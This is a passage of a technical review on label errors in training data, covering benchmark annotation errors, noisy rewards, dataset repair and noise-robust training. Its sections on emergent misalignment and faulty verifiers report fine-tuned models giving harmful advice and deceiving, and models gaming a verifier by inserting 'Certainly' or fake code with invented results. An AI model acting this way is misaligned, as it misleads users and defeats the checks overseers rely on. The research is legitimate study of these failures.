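The test set probably contained errors too. An earlier team had corrected 161 of its 498 examples, but a separate audit, on which Zhu and Kang also worked, found errors in 263. About 100 faulty examples may therefore have remained. A model trained on similar errors could have gained points on them, in which case the true gap would be larger.

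#### How the errors arise

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes that audit. An AI agent examined each example by running test queries on the database, and experts reviewed every problem it reported. When the experts saw an error recur, they looked for it in other questions about the same database. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD's small test set and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark.

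| Problem | BIRD (263 faulty examples) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty examples) |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or its structure | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator's knowledge of the subject is wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Some examples have more than one problem. The ambiguous questions may have no single right answer, so not all of the 263 keys are simply wrong. A random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's full development set gave a similar result, with 48 needing correction.

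Many of the errors are systematic:

- Five questions about schools also count school districts, because the keys leave out a filter on a column that the documentation calls "unuseful".
- Nine questions calculate a patient's age by subtracting years, which makes anyone whose birthday is still to come a year too old.
- Three questions treat "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten.
- Four Spider queries stop at midnight at the start of the last day and miss the rest of it.

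Some of the hints that BIRD supplies with its questions contain the wrong rule, such as the faulty age formula or the wrong definition of K-12. A model that follows one of these hints will match the answer key, so training rewards the error from the start.

A wrong query can also be harmless if it happens to return the right result. For six of the 100 examples, Jin and colleagues had to change the data in the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass. The error rate in the answer keys can therefore be higher than the error rate in the rewards.

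Correcting those 100 examples also changed the ranking of 16 database agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, losing credit on two examples because it had left out the same keyword that the annotators had.

### When noisy rewards still point the right way

Two error rates determine how informative a reward is. Let α be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward (false positives) and β the share of right answers that do not (false negatives). A right answer earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α. The difference is

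$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except −J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is above 0 and take over when it is below 0. At J = 0 there is no overall direction. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6 and the model still learns, only more slowly.

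Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards while training a small Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. Real training stops sooner, and Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6% to 16.0% at J = 0.3, compared to 20.8% with clean rewards.

The theory assumes that α and β are the same for every question. Suppose instead that a dataset has ten equally common kinds of question, and one faulty template produced every key for one kind. Answers to that kind split as in the worked group, with six right, four matching the wrong key and six wrong in other ways. For the other nine kinds, half of the answers are right.

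| Questions | Right answers refused (β) | Wrong answers rewarded (α) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty kind | 100% | 40% | −0.40 |
| Other nine kinds | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| All together | 8% | 5% | 0.87 |

Training goes almost as well as with clean keys on nine of the ten kinds of question, but on the tenth the model learns the wrong answer. An auditor who saw only the overall J of 0.87 would not expect this failure, so auditors have to measure error rates separately for each template or pipeline step.

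Training on questions with correct answer keys can also improve a model's accuracy on questions with wrong keys. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on both kinds of question rose together early in training, before accuracy on those with wrong keys fell behind. This effect probably helps less when a faulty template produces the wrong keys, because all the closely related questions reward the same error.

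Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, confirmed that overall error rates can mislead. They trained models on sums with decimals and added a different fault to the verifier in each run:

- When it rejected correct answers written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned normally, though later.
- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word and stopped improving too early.
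- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote fake code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.
- When it accepted answers close to the right one, the model stopped improving too early. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer allowed fewer errors but led to worse results.

These faults were in the verifier, and the answer keys were correct. But the last result matters for any dataset that accepts approximate answers, such as MedCalc-Bench.

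### Correcting for the noise

If the error rates are known, software can adjust the rewards. The standard adjustment, called backward correction, replaces each reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

On average, this gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction becomes unstable as J approaches 0, because its denominator also approaches 0. It has no effect if the software applies it before computing advantages, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. A related method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, which a second verifier can estimate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers.

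According to Gupta and Joshi, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the verifier rejected right answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 points on maths with a similar method.

Zhu and Kang tried forward correction and four other variants of GRPO on training data in which half of the keys were wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean keys, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO with the same wrong keys. Forward correction failed even when given the true error rate. An overall rate doesn't identify which keys are wrong, so the method adjusts the good and bad ones alike. On BIRD, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples.

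Yang and colleagues had more success by changing individual keys. Their method, Online Label Refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer becomes more frequent during training and stays the same, it replaces the key. Across error rates from 10% to 90%, the method raised maths scores by an average of 3.6 points with inactive wrong keys and 3.9 with active ones. Scores on other subjects rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points. When half of the keys were wrong and inactive, the average maths score rose from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with 10% wrong keys.

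The two sets of results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. Yang and colleagues planted errors in maths problems, and their theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. In the worked example, six answers in the group are right and four match the key, so the majority could correct it. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were the model's own most common answers, so the majority would agree with the wrong key at the start of training. The majority would also agree with a wrong key from a faulty template if the model usually makes the same mistake.

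Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked for Zhu and Kang's errors. An auditor with limited time can have the model answer each suspect question 16 times before training, then start with the keys that match some but not all of its answers. Keys that match every answer also need checking, because the model may make the same error.

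## Effects of wrong training answers outside their own subject

A model that learns a wrong kidney formula gets kidney questions wrong, and the tuned study-abroad advisor gave false advice about studying abroad. Some wrong answers also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training data never mentions. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice.

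### How researchers measure it

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misbehaviour that comes from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training subject, and does not simply reflect lost ability. Under this definition, giving more bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice does not count as emergent misalignment.

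In the usual test, the model answers each of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The results depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues picked these eight after seeing that they produced interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Harmless training data can also produce some "misaligned" answers. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, models trained on aesthetic preferences gave such answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences 4.5%. A rate of a few per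 cent is therefore hard to interpret without a control model trained on correct answers.

### Wrong advice in eight fields

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on wrong advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each request, it wrote a correct reply, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of replies and tested it on 44 prompts, counting only answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

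Models misbehaved broadly after training on any of the wrong sets, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong replies had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Models trained on obviously wrong replies gave more absurd answers, which the scoring counted as incoherent instead of misaligned, and this may explain part of the difference.

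Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. But that grader rewarded inaccuracy in general, whereas a faulty answer key rewards one particular wrong answer and usually appears alongside many correct keys.

The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. All 12 did after training on reckless medical advice, but many of the test prompts were about harm and safety, which are close to that subject. Among the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the two newest changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. The researchers suggest that their training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture, so its result is weak evidence that newer models are immune.

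### Features tied to a kind of speaker

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Measure how active each feature is on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers.
2. Keep the 1,000 whose activity suggests that they matter most.
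3. Strengthen each one artificially in the original model, and weaken the most promising ones in the misaligned models, to see whether behaviour changes.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features are most active.

Ten features remained. The most influential, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others are tied to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

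One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to predict text by many kinds of speaker. When every fine-tuning answer is bad advice, strengthening the features for a malicious or sarcastic speaker makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The same features also affect answers on other subjects.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They found that misbehaviour was stronger on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between misbehaviour and distance from that data. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carries over between models.

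The effect may be harder to reverse than it first seemed. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for reply length.

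### Does 10% wrong data do harm?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong training answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, except that code had no subtle set. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 synthetic questions in each field and to general questions that might reveal harmful intent.

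The table shows the results for obvious errors. The first four result columns count poor or dangerous answers within the field, and the last two give the share of harmful answers to the general questions.

| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law | General questions, finance model | General questions, law model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
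| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues found harmful answers to the general questions only when at least 75% of the training data was wrong. At 10%, none of the models gave more poor or dangerous answers than the original GPT-4o. Subtle errors did more harm at 90%, with harmful answer rates of 38.9% for finance and 46.5% for law, but the rates were also zero at 50% and below. The true rates for health are unknown because the table of harmful answers repeats the finance figures. These results do not support the claim in the paper's conclusion that 10% wrong data already causes "a dramatic drop in both technical performance and safety". In the results section, Ouyang and colleagues call the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data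 insignificant.

One measure, the number of "excellent" answers about finance, did fall sharply, from 89 for the original model to 16 for the model trained on 10% wrong data. But the model trained on 50% wrong data gave 17, so the drop probably comes from fine-tuning itself, perhaps through a change in style. The study didn't include a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, which would have settled this.

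The zeros don't prove that the models are safe either. A rate of 2.3% suggests that about 44 answers were graded, and by the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 44 is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%. Each model gave only its most probable answer to each question, so the test could have missed occasional misbehaviour. The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 answers, agreement between the two, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.63.

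Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The toxic-persona feature became more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, even though the model still passed the behavioural test at that level.

### Good data can hide the effect

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When instructed to answer in a code-like format, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Training on 10,000 helpful replies afterwards reduced the rate in this format to 0.41%.

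Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of faulty examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that faulty examples sharing a cue can have little influence on their own, yet produce hidden behaviour tied to that cue when similar clean examples without it are added to the training set. The contrast may lead the model to link the behaviour to the cue instead of to the task as a whole. An auditor therefore cannot judge a suspect batch by training on it alone, and has to test a model trained on the full mixture.

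### Mistakes made in good faith

In nearly all these experiments, the bad answers were deliberate, whereas the wrong labels in an audited dataset are mostly honest mistakes, often confined to one formula or template and usually mixed with correct labels. No published study appears to show that such errors cause broad misbehaviour.

In the closest test, reported in an appendix to the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on flawed data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on sound data, and the toxic-persona feature was not very active. This is reassuring, but models began to lose coherence after only 5 to 10 training steps, so those that remained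 coherent had probably trained very little. Wang and colleagues do not rule out an effect from other human data.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. For a maths problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution arrives at 110, while a very wrong one arrives at 240 and includes a misreading of the question. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest maths errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The less probable the training answers were under the original model, the more misaligned the trained model became.

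The same researchers also trained models on one false fact at a time, which is closer to a systematic label error. Misalignment was greatest when the model stated the false fact but its internal activity still favoured the true one. It was usually lower when the training data presented the false fact as part of a coherent story. However, every example in these datasets supported the false fact, and a model had written the examples under instructions to support it.

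A plausible calculation error is probably at the mild end of this scale. A label that contradicts something the model has learned well could be riskier. Such labels should have a high out-of-sample loss, so checking the labels with the highest loss first may remove the errors most likely to affect other subjects. Safety filters can't replace this check, since Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

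### Checks after fine-tuning

If a dataset has known errors, a few tests outside its subject are worth the small cost:

- Run the same tests on the original model and on a model trained on the corrected labels. Without the second, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the errors from that of fine-tuning.
- Ask general questions both plainly and in the dataset's own format, using its templates and system prompt.
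- Test truthfulness and deception separately. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, a set of wrong maths answers scored 0.00 on the usual eight questions, yet deception rose by 31% of the room it had left to rise.
- Measure general ability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has become less capable can look dishonest.
- Use many different questions and have a person read the answers that the judge flags. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 independent answers with no failures, and repeated answers to one question are not independent.
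- Test checkpoints saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs on insecure code while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the training task. It would probably not remove a consistent label error, which a model can learn from the start.

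## Repairing the dataset and retraining

Several of these checks need a second model trained on corrected labels. To train one, the auditor has to decide what to do with each wrong label. The choice depends mainly on what caused the error and whether the question has an answer.

### Five ways to treat a wrong label

If the auditor has found the faulty step and still has its inputs, it is usually best to correct the step and regenerate every label that passed through it. This also corrects wrong labels that nobody had noticed, and the next version of the dataset won't contain the same error. But a mistake in the repair spreads just as widely, so an expert should check a sample of the new labels.

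Relabelling items one at a time suits errors that have no common cause or that need case-by-case judgement. It is slow, and it can leave a template only partly repaired. If reviewers correct 30 of a template's 100 wrong labels, most of the labels still follow the wrong rule. A reviewer who finds several errors from one template should therefore check all of its labels.

Dropping examples is quick because nobody has to know the right answer. Li and colleagues' image models improved when retrained without the flagged examples. But a faulty template may be the only source of one kind of question, and a model trained without its examples learns nothing about that kind. If a model selects the examples to drop, some will be rare cases with correct labels.

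When the input lacks the information needed to answer a question, curators can change the label to "cannot be determined". This keeps the example and teaches the model to abstain, as the "unknown" labels in the corrected MedCalc-Bench training data may have done. The change has to cover every unanswerable question of the same kind, because any that keep an invented number teach the model to make up an answer. The scoring software also has to accept the new label as an answer.

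The last option leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts the training loss to allow for known error rates. It takes little expert time but works only for certain kinds of error.

### A repaired template against item-by-item review

Suppose a script calculated 2,000 labels from patient notes, 1,000 for men and 1,000 for women, and multiplied by the wrong number for men. An earlier step had also copied a wrong value from 2% of the notes, equally often for men and women. The dataset then has 1,020 wrong labels, including all 1,000 for men and 20 for women.

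A physician needs six minutes to check a label. She corrects 90% of the wrong labels she checks and changes 2% of the right ones.

| | Review every label | Repair the script |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and correcting errors | 2,000 labels, 200 hours | Compare the formula with its published source, 3 hours |
| Checking the new labels | None | 100 random labels, 10 hours |
| Total expert time | 200 hours | 13 hours |
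| Wrong labels left | About 122 | 40 |

The repaired script gives better labels and takes about a fifteenth of the expert time. The 40 remaining errors come from the miscopied values, which changing the formula can't correct. About two of them should appear in the sample of 100, and they would lead the auditor to the earlier step.

Software can also check the repair with little extra work by comparing the old and new labels. The repair should have changed every man's label and no woman's label. Any other pattern means the repair did something unintended.

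Repairing the script takes 13 hours regardless of how many labels it produced, and reviewing 130 labels takes the same time. For a calculator with only 20 questions, as in the MedCalc-Bench test set, reviewing all 20 is faster, at two hours, but the script will still be wrong the next time someone runs it.

### Relabelling SemCor

When people wrote the labels, there is no script to repair. SemCor is a collection of English texts in which annotators labeled each word with its sense from WordNet, a large lexical database. Researchers have trained systems on it for years, and the best results on the standard test stayed between about 79% and 83%. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the labels were limiting these results.

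GPT-5.5 relabelled all 226,036 annotated words. For each word, the model received the sentence containing it, the five sentences before and the one after, and a list of possible senses with definitions, synonyms and examples, and then chose one sense. The relabelling cost $866. At one minute per word, a lexicographer would have needed almost 3,800 hours. A second relabelling with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, cost $155.

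GPT-5.5 disagreed with 21.3% of the original labels and Gemma with 21.9%. Both disagreed most often on verbs, about 30% of the time. In one case, the SemCor label for "improved" in "improved employee morale" was a sense about becoming more valuable or profitable, and the new label was the sense about better quality. No expert checked a sample of the changes, so these disagreement rates can't be read as error rates.

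Philippov and colleagues then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021 on each set of labels, without changing their design or training settings. The table shows accuracy on two test sets that the relabelling did not change. People annotated the first, and a linguist later corrected part of it to make the second.

| System | Training labels | Original test set | Linguist-corrected test set |
|---|---|---|---|
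| BEM | Original | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| BEM | GPT-5.5 | 81.1 (+3.4) | 83.3 (+6.2) |
| BEM | Gemma | 79.8 (+2.2) | 82.9 (+5.7) |
| ESCHER | Original | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| ESCHER | GPT-5.5 | 82.4 (+2.8) | 84.8 (+5.5) |
| ESCHER | Gemma | 81.6 (+2.0) | 83.5 (+4.2) |
| ConSeC | Original | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| ConSeC | GPT-5.5 | 84.1 (+2.4) | 87.6 (+5.3) |
| ConSeC | Gemma | 84.1 (+2.5) | 87.5 (+5.2) |

The gains are larger on the corrected test set, where a system no longer loses points for disagreeing with a wrong label. Part of the difference is probably because the corrected set also leaves out words with only one possible sense. No system can get those words wrong, so leaving them out makes any improvement look bigger.

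#### Did the systems just learn to imitate GPT-5.5?

A system that had only learned GPT-5.5's tendencies would be unlikely to score higher against labels that people wrote years earlier. Results were similar with Gemma, a model from a different developer, which also makes a quirk of GPT-5.5 an unlikely explanation.

WordNet lists the most common sense of a word first, and always choosing that sense already gives a fairly good score. Relabelling reduced the share of first senses from 73.7% to 68.1%, so the gains are unlikely to come from following this convention more closely. With the GPT-5.5 labels, accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test words whose correct sense is not the first, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. The original annotators had probably chosen the first sense too often, and the older systems had learned to do the same.

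To compare better labels with a better model, Philippov and colleagues also built a modern version of BEM. On the original test set, the new labels raised the old BEM's score by 3.4 points, the modern design with the old labels raised it by 3.2, and the two together raised it by 6.0. Repairing the labels therefore helped about as much as several years of progress in model design.

The three older systems were trained only once on each set of labels, so the small differences between them mean little. The experiment shows only that the new labels are better on the whole. Thousands of the roughly 48,000 changes could be wrong, and a systematic mistake on a few words would hardly affect the average.

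### Correcting the test labels with lexicographers

The same team used people to review the test labels. They first ran eight versions of GPT-5.5, with different settings and prompts, on the linguist-corrected set of 4,917 words and selected the 363 items where at least six answers differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each item or marked it as unanswerable. They could not see the old label or which answer came from a model, but the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or automatic systems had marked as plausible, which may have influenced their choices.

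A rule fixed in advance determined each label from the three lexicographers' choices. If at least two chose the same sense, that sense became the label. If at least two found the item unanswerable, or all three gave different answers, the item was excluded.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Label changed | 211 |
| Old label confirmed | 96 |
| Removed because at least two could not answer | 27 |
| Removed because there was no majority | 29 |

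The corrected test set, lexEN, has 4,861 items. One of the removed items was the word "mute", in a remark that it would help if political leaders were mute. The only listed sense was about being unable to speak because of deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to answer. Removing the item was reasonable because the test required models to choose a listed sense.

All three agreed on only 35.5% of the 363 items. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several reviewers and corrects for chance, was 0.537. The items were unusually hard, but much of the disagreement came from WordNet's very fine distinctions between senses. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, full agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. Having fewer options raises agreement anyway, but merging senses at random into groups of the same sizes raised kappa by only 0.093 on average, less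 than half as much. When experts keep choosing different fine senses for an item, a coarser label may be a better repair than a majority vote.

The 211 changes come only from flagged items, and nobody reviewed the other 4,554 labels. Five model families that had no part in the selection unanimously disputed only 16 of those labels, but the models may share some errors with the old labels.

#### When training and test labels share a model's habits

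GPT-5.5 relabelled the training data, and the lexicographers reviewed only the test labels it disagreed with, so no other test labels could change. The three systems trained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 6.8 to 7.9 points on lexEN, the corrected test set, compared with 5.3 to 6.2 points on the uncorrected version. The extra gain may reflect more accurate test labels, GPT-5.5's labelling tendencies affecting both the training and test labels, or both. Philippov and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the two older test sets.

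Using a different model for one of the two jobs would only partly solve the problem. On the 307 reviewed items that remained in lexEN, three leading models from different developers agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.79) than the lexicographers did (0.60). With related senses merged, agreement between the models reached 0.93. The models can also make the same mistake, as when all three read "negotiation" in "negotiation text" as a discussion, while the lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating.

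### Correcting a language model's labels in Thai

A small set of human labels can also repair a much larger set generated by a model. Thai is written without spaces between words, so software has to find the boundaries. In *khammoon*, Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026) wrote a guideline for splitting Thai text into its smallest meaningful units and had a Qwen model apply it to about 70 million characters.

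The model found 96.9% of the boundaries in a human-labelled sample, but most of its misses followed a pattern. It kept common compounds whole, including the words for "book", "law" and "Bangkok", where the guideline splits them. Just 20 strings accounted for 39% of the missed boundaries inside Thai text. The researchers corrected the labels in two rounds, using 1,484 human-labelled sentences:

1. They listed the strings that the human annotators had split the same way every time, and applied those splits throughout the large dataset. Together with some fixes to Latin words and markers, this added 558,217 boundaries and removed 115,946.
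2. They trained a small model on the result, fine-tuned it on the human sentences and used it to split the Thai text again. This extended the correction to strings that the human sentences did not contain, adding 101,130 boundaries and removing 130,006.

The table gives boundary F1 on 768 other human-labelled sentences. In the last two columns, the model was first trained on the large dataset and then fine-tuned again, either on human labels alone or on an equal mixture of human and model-written labels.

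| Model-written labels | No second stage | Human labels only | Equal mixture | Loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.9772 | 0.9971 | 0.9928 | 0.0043 |
| After round 1 | 0.9916 | 0.9970 | 0.9957 | 0.0013 |
| After round 2 | 0.9955 | 0.9974 | 0.9972 | 0.0002 |

Models fine-tuned on human labels alone scored nearly the same whichever labels they were trained on first, so the correction made little difference to that score. However, the human-labeled sentences never mention COVID-19 and always split words at hyphens, and a model fine-tuned only on them split "COVID-19" into three pieces. Mixing in the large dataset prevents such losses. With uncorrected labels, it also brings back some of the original errors, but after two rounds of correction this problem had almost disappeared.

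The 768 sentences came from the same collection as those used for the correction, which may inflate the results. On 2,000 documents from a different source, a model trained on uncorrected labels scored 0.962, the same as the Qwen model that wrote those labels. The released model scored 0.992, but it was also trained directly on human sentences, so the corrected labels explain only part of that gain.

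Deciding what a corrected label should be was much easier in this repair than in SemCor's, because the Thai guideline has a written rule for almost every case. Three annotators who followed it independently had a kappa of about 0.99 on ordinary text. The lexicographers' kappa of 0.537 comes from items chosen for their difficulty, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Training with a table of confusion rates

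If relabelling is impossible, training can allow for the errors. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, do this with the table T from the definition of class-dependent noise. Suppose that 30% of pneumonia reports carry the label "normal", while normal reports are always labelled correctly:

| True class | Labelled "pneumonia" | Labelled "normal" |
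|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Normal | 0 | 1 |

In the forward correction, the model predicts the true class, and the table converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. For a recorded label j, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sum_i T_{ij}\, p_i$$

where p_i is the model's probability for true class i. Take a group of borderline reports of which 60% are really pneumonia. Only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of them carry that label, so ordinary training moves the model towards 0.42 and it answers "normal". With the correction, the loss is lowest when 0.7p = 0.42, which gives p = 0.6, and the model answers "pneumonia".

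A backward correction uses the inverse of the table instead. An example labelled "pneumonia" gets 1.43 times its usual loss minus 0.43 times the loss for "normal", and an example labelled "normal" keeps its usual loss. For a true pneumonia report, the average is

$$0.7\,(1.43\,L_{\text{pneumonia}} - 0.43\,L_{\text{normal}}) + 0.3\,L_{\text{normal}} \approx L_{\text{pneumonia}}$$

so the errors cancel out. Patrini and colleagues proved that, if the table is known and invertible, both corrections lead to the same best model as clean labels would. The forward version worked better in their experiments.

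The table of error rates is rarely known. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training a model without correction and checking the probabilities it predicts for examples that clearly belong to one class. For a report that is certainly pneumonia, the model should predict about 0.7 for "pneumonia" and 0.3 for "normal", and these two numbers give the first row of the table. Errors in this estimate were the main obstacle to near-perfect results. Experts can measure the rates instead, but if they find 30 mislabelled reports among 100 random pneumonia reports, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 22% to 40%.

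#### Why the correction fails on a faulty rule

Both corrections assume that every pneumonia report has the same 30% chance of a wrong label. Now suppose that a script mislabels all the pneumonia reports with a certain wording, which make up 30% of the total, and none of the others. The table of rates is exactly the same, but the results are not:

| Reports | Really pneumonia | Labelled pneumonia | Ordinary training | Forward correction |
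|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, borderline cases | 60% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Faulty script, affected wording | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty script, borderline cases with other wording | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Every report with the affected wording is labelled "normal", so the model still learns to answer "normal" for them. The other reports were labelled correctly, and the correction introduces an error there. It raises a predicted pneumonia probability of 0.40 to 0.57, so the model now reports pneumonia in cases that are more often normal.

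A separate table for the affected wording would not help. Every report with that wording is labelled "normal" whether or not the patient has pneumonia, so the labels contain no information about the true class and the table has no inverse. An auditor who knows which wording causes the error can correct the script without such a table. The reward corrections that Zhu and Kang tried have a similar weakness.

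### Noise-robust fine-tuning in 2026

Other methods for training on noisy labels include using a loss that gives less weight to labels with very low probability under the model, and selecting examples that the model fits early in training. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* also describes label refurbishment, which trains on a blend of the recorded label and the model's own prediction. These methods often depend on wrong labels disagreeing with the model's predictions, so consistent errors are a problem for them too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work showing that BERT withstands artificial noise but does much worse with realistic errors that depend on the input.

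Recent tests of noise-robust training on labels written by language models show small gains. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) fine-tuned small models to find names and other terms in four datasets. Four existing noise-robust losses changed the average F1 on each dataset by less than one point. The researchers' own method ignores some of the words for which the model's prediction differs from the label, and has variants for different types of error, such as missed names or wrong categories. The best variant for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but choosing it requires some clean labels to find out which type of error is most common. Combining the variants for missed names and for other errors removed too much useful data and usually made the model worse.

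Knowing which labels are wrong makes much larger gains possible. When Merdjanovska and colleagues ignored all the wrong labels and only those, which they could identify because they had clean copies, the model did nearly as well as one trained on clean data. In another of the paper's comparisons, clean labels beat the language model's labels by 9 to 17 points. Finding the wrong labels is therefore likely to improve a model more than spending the same time choosing a loss function.

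If several people labelled the data, their identities are also useful. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, learn a reliability β for each annotator during fine-tuning. The method treats a label y, one of K options, as the model's own answer with probability β and as a random guess otherwise:

$$P(y) = \beta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

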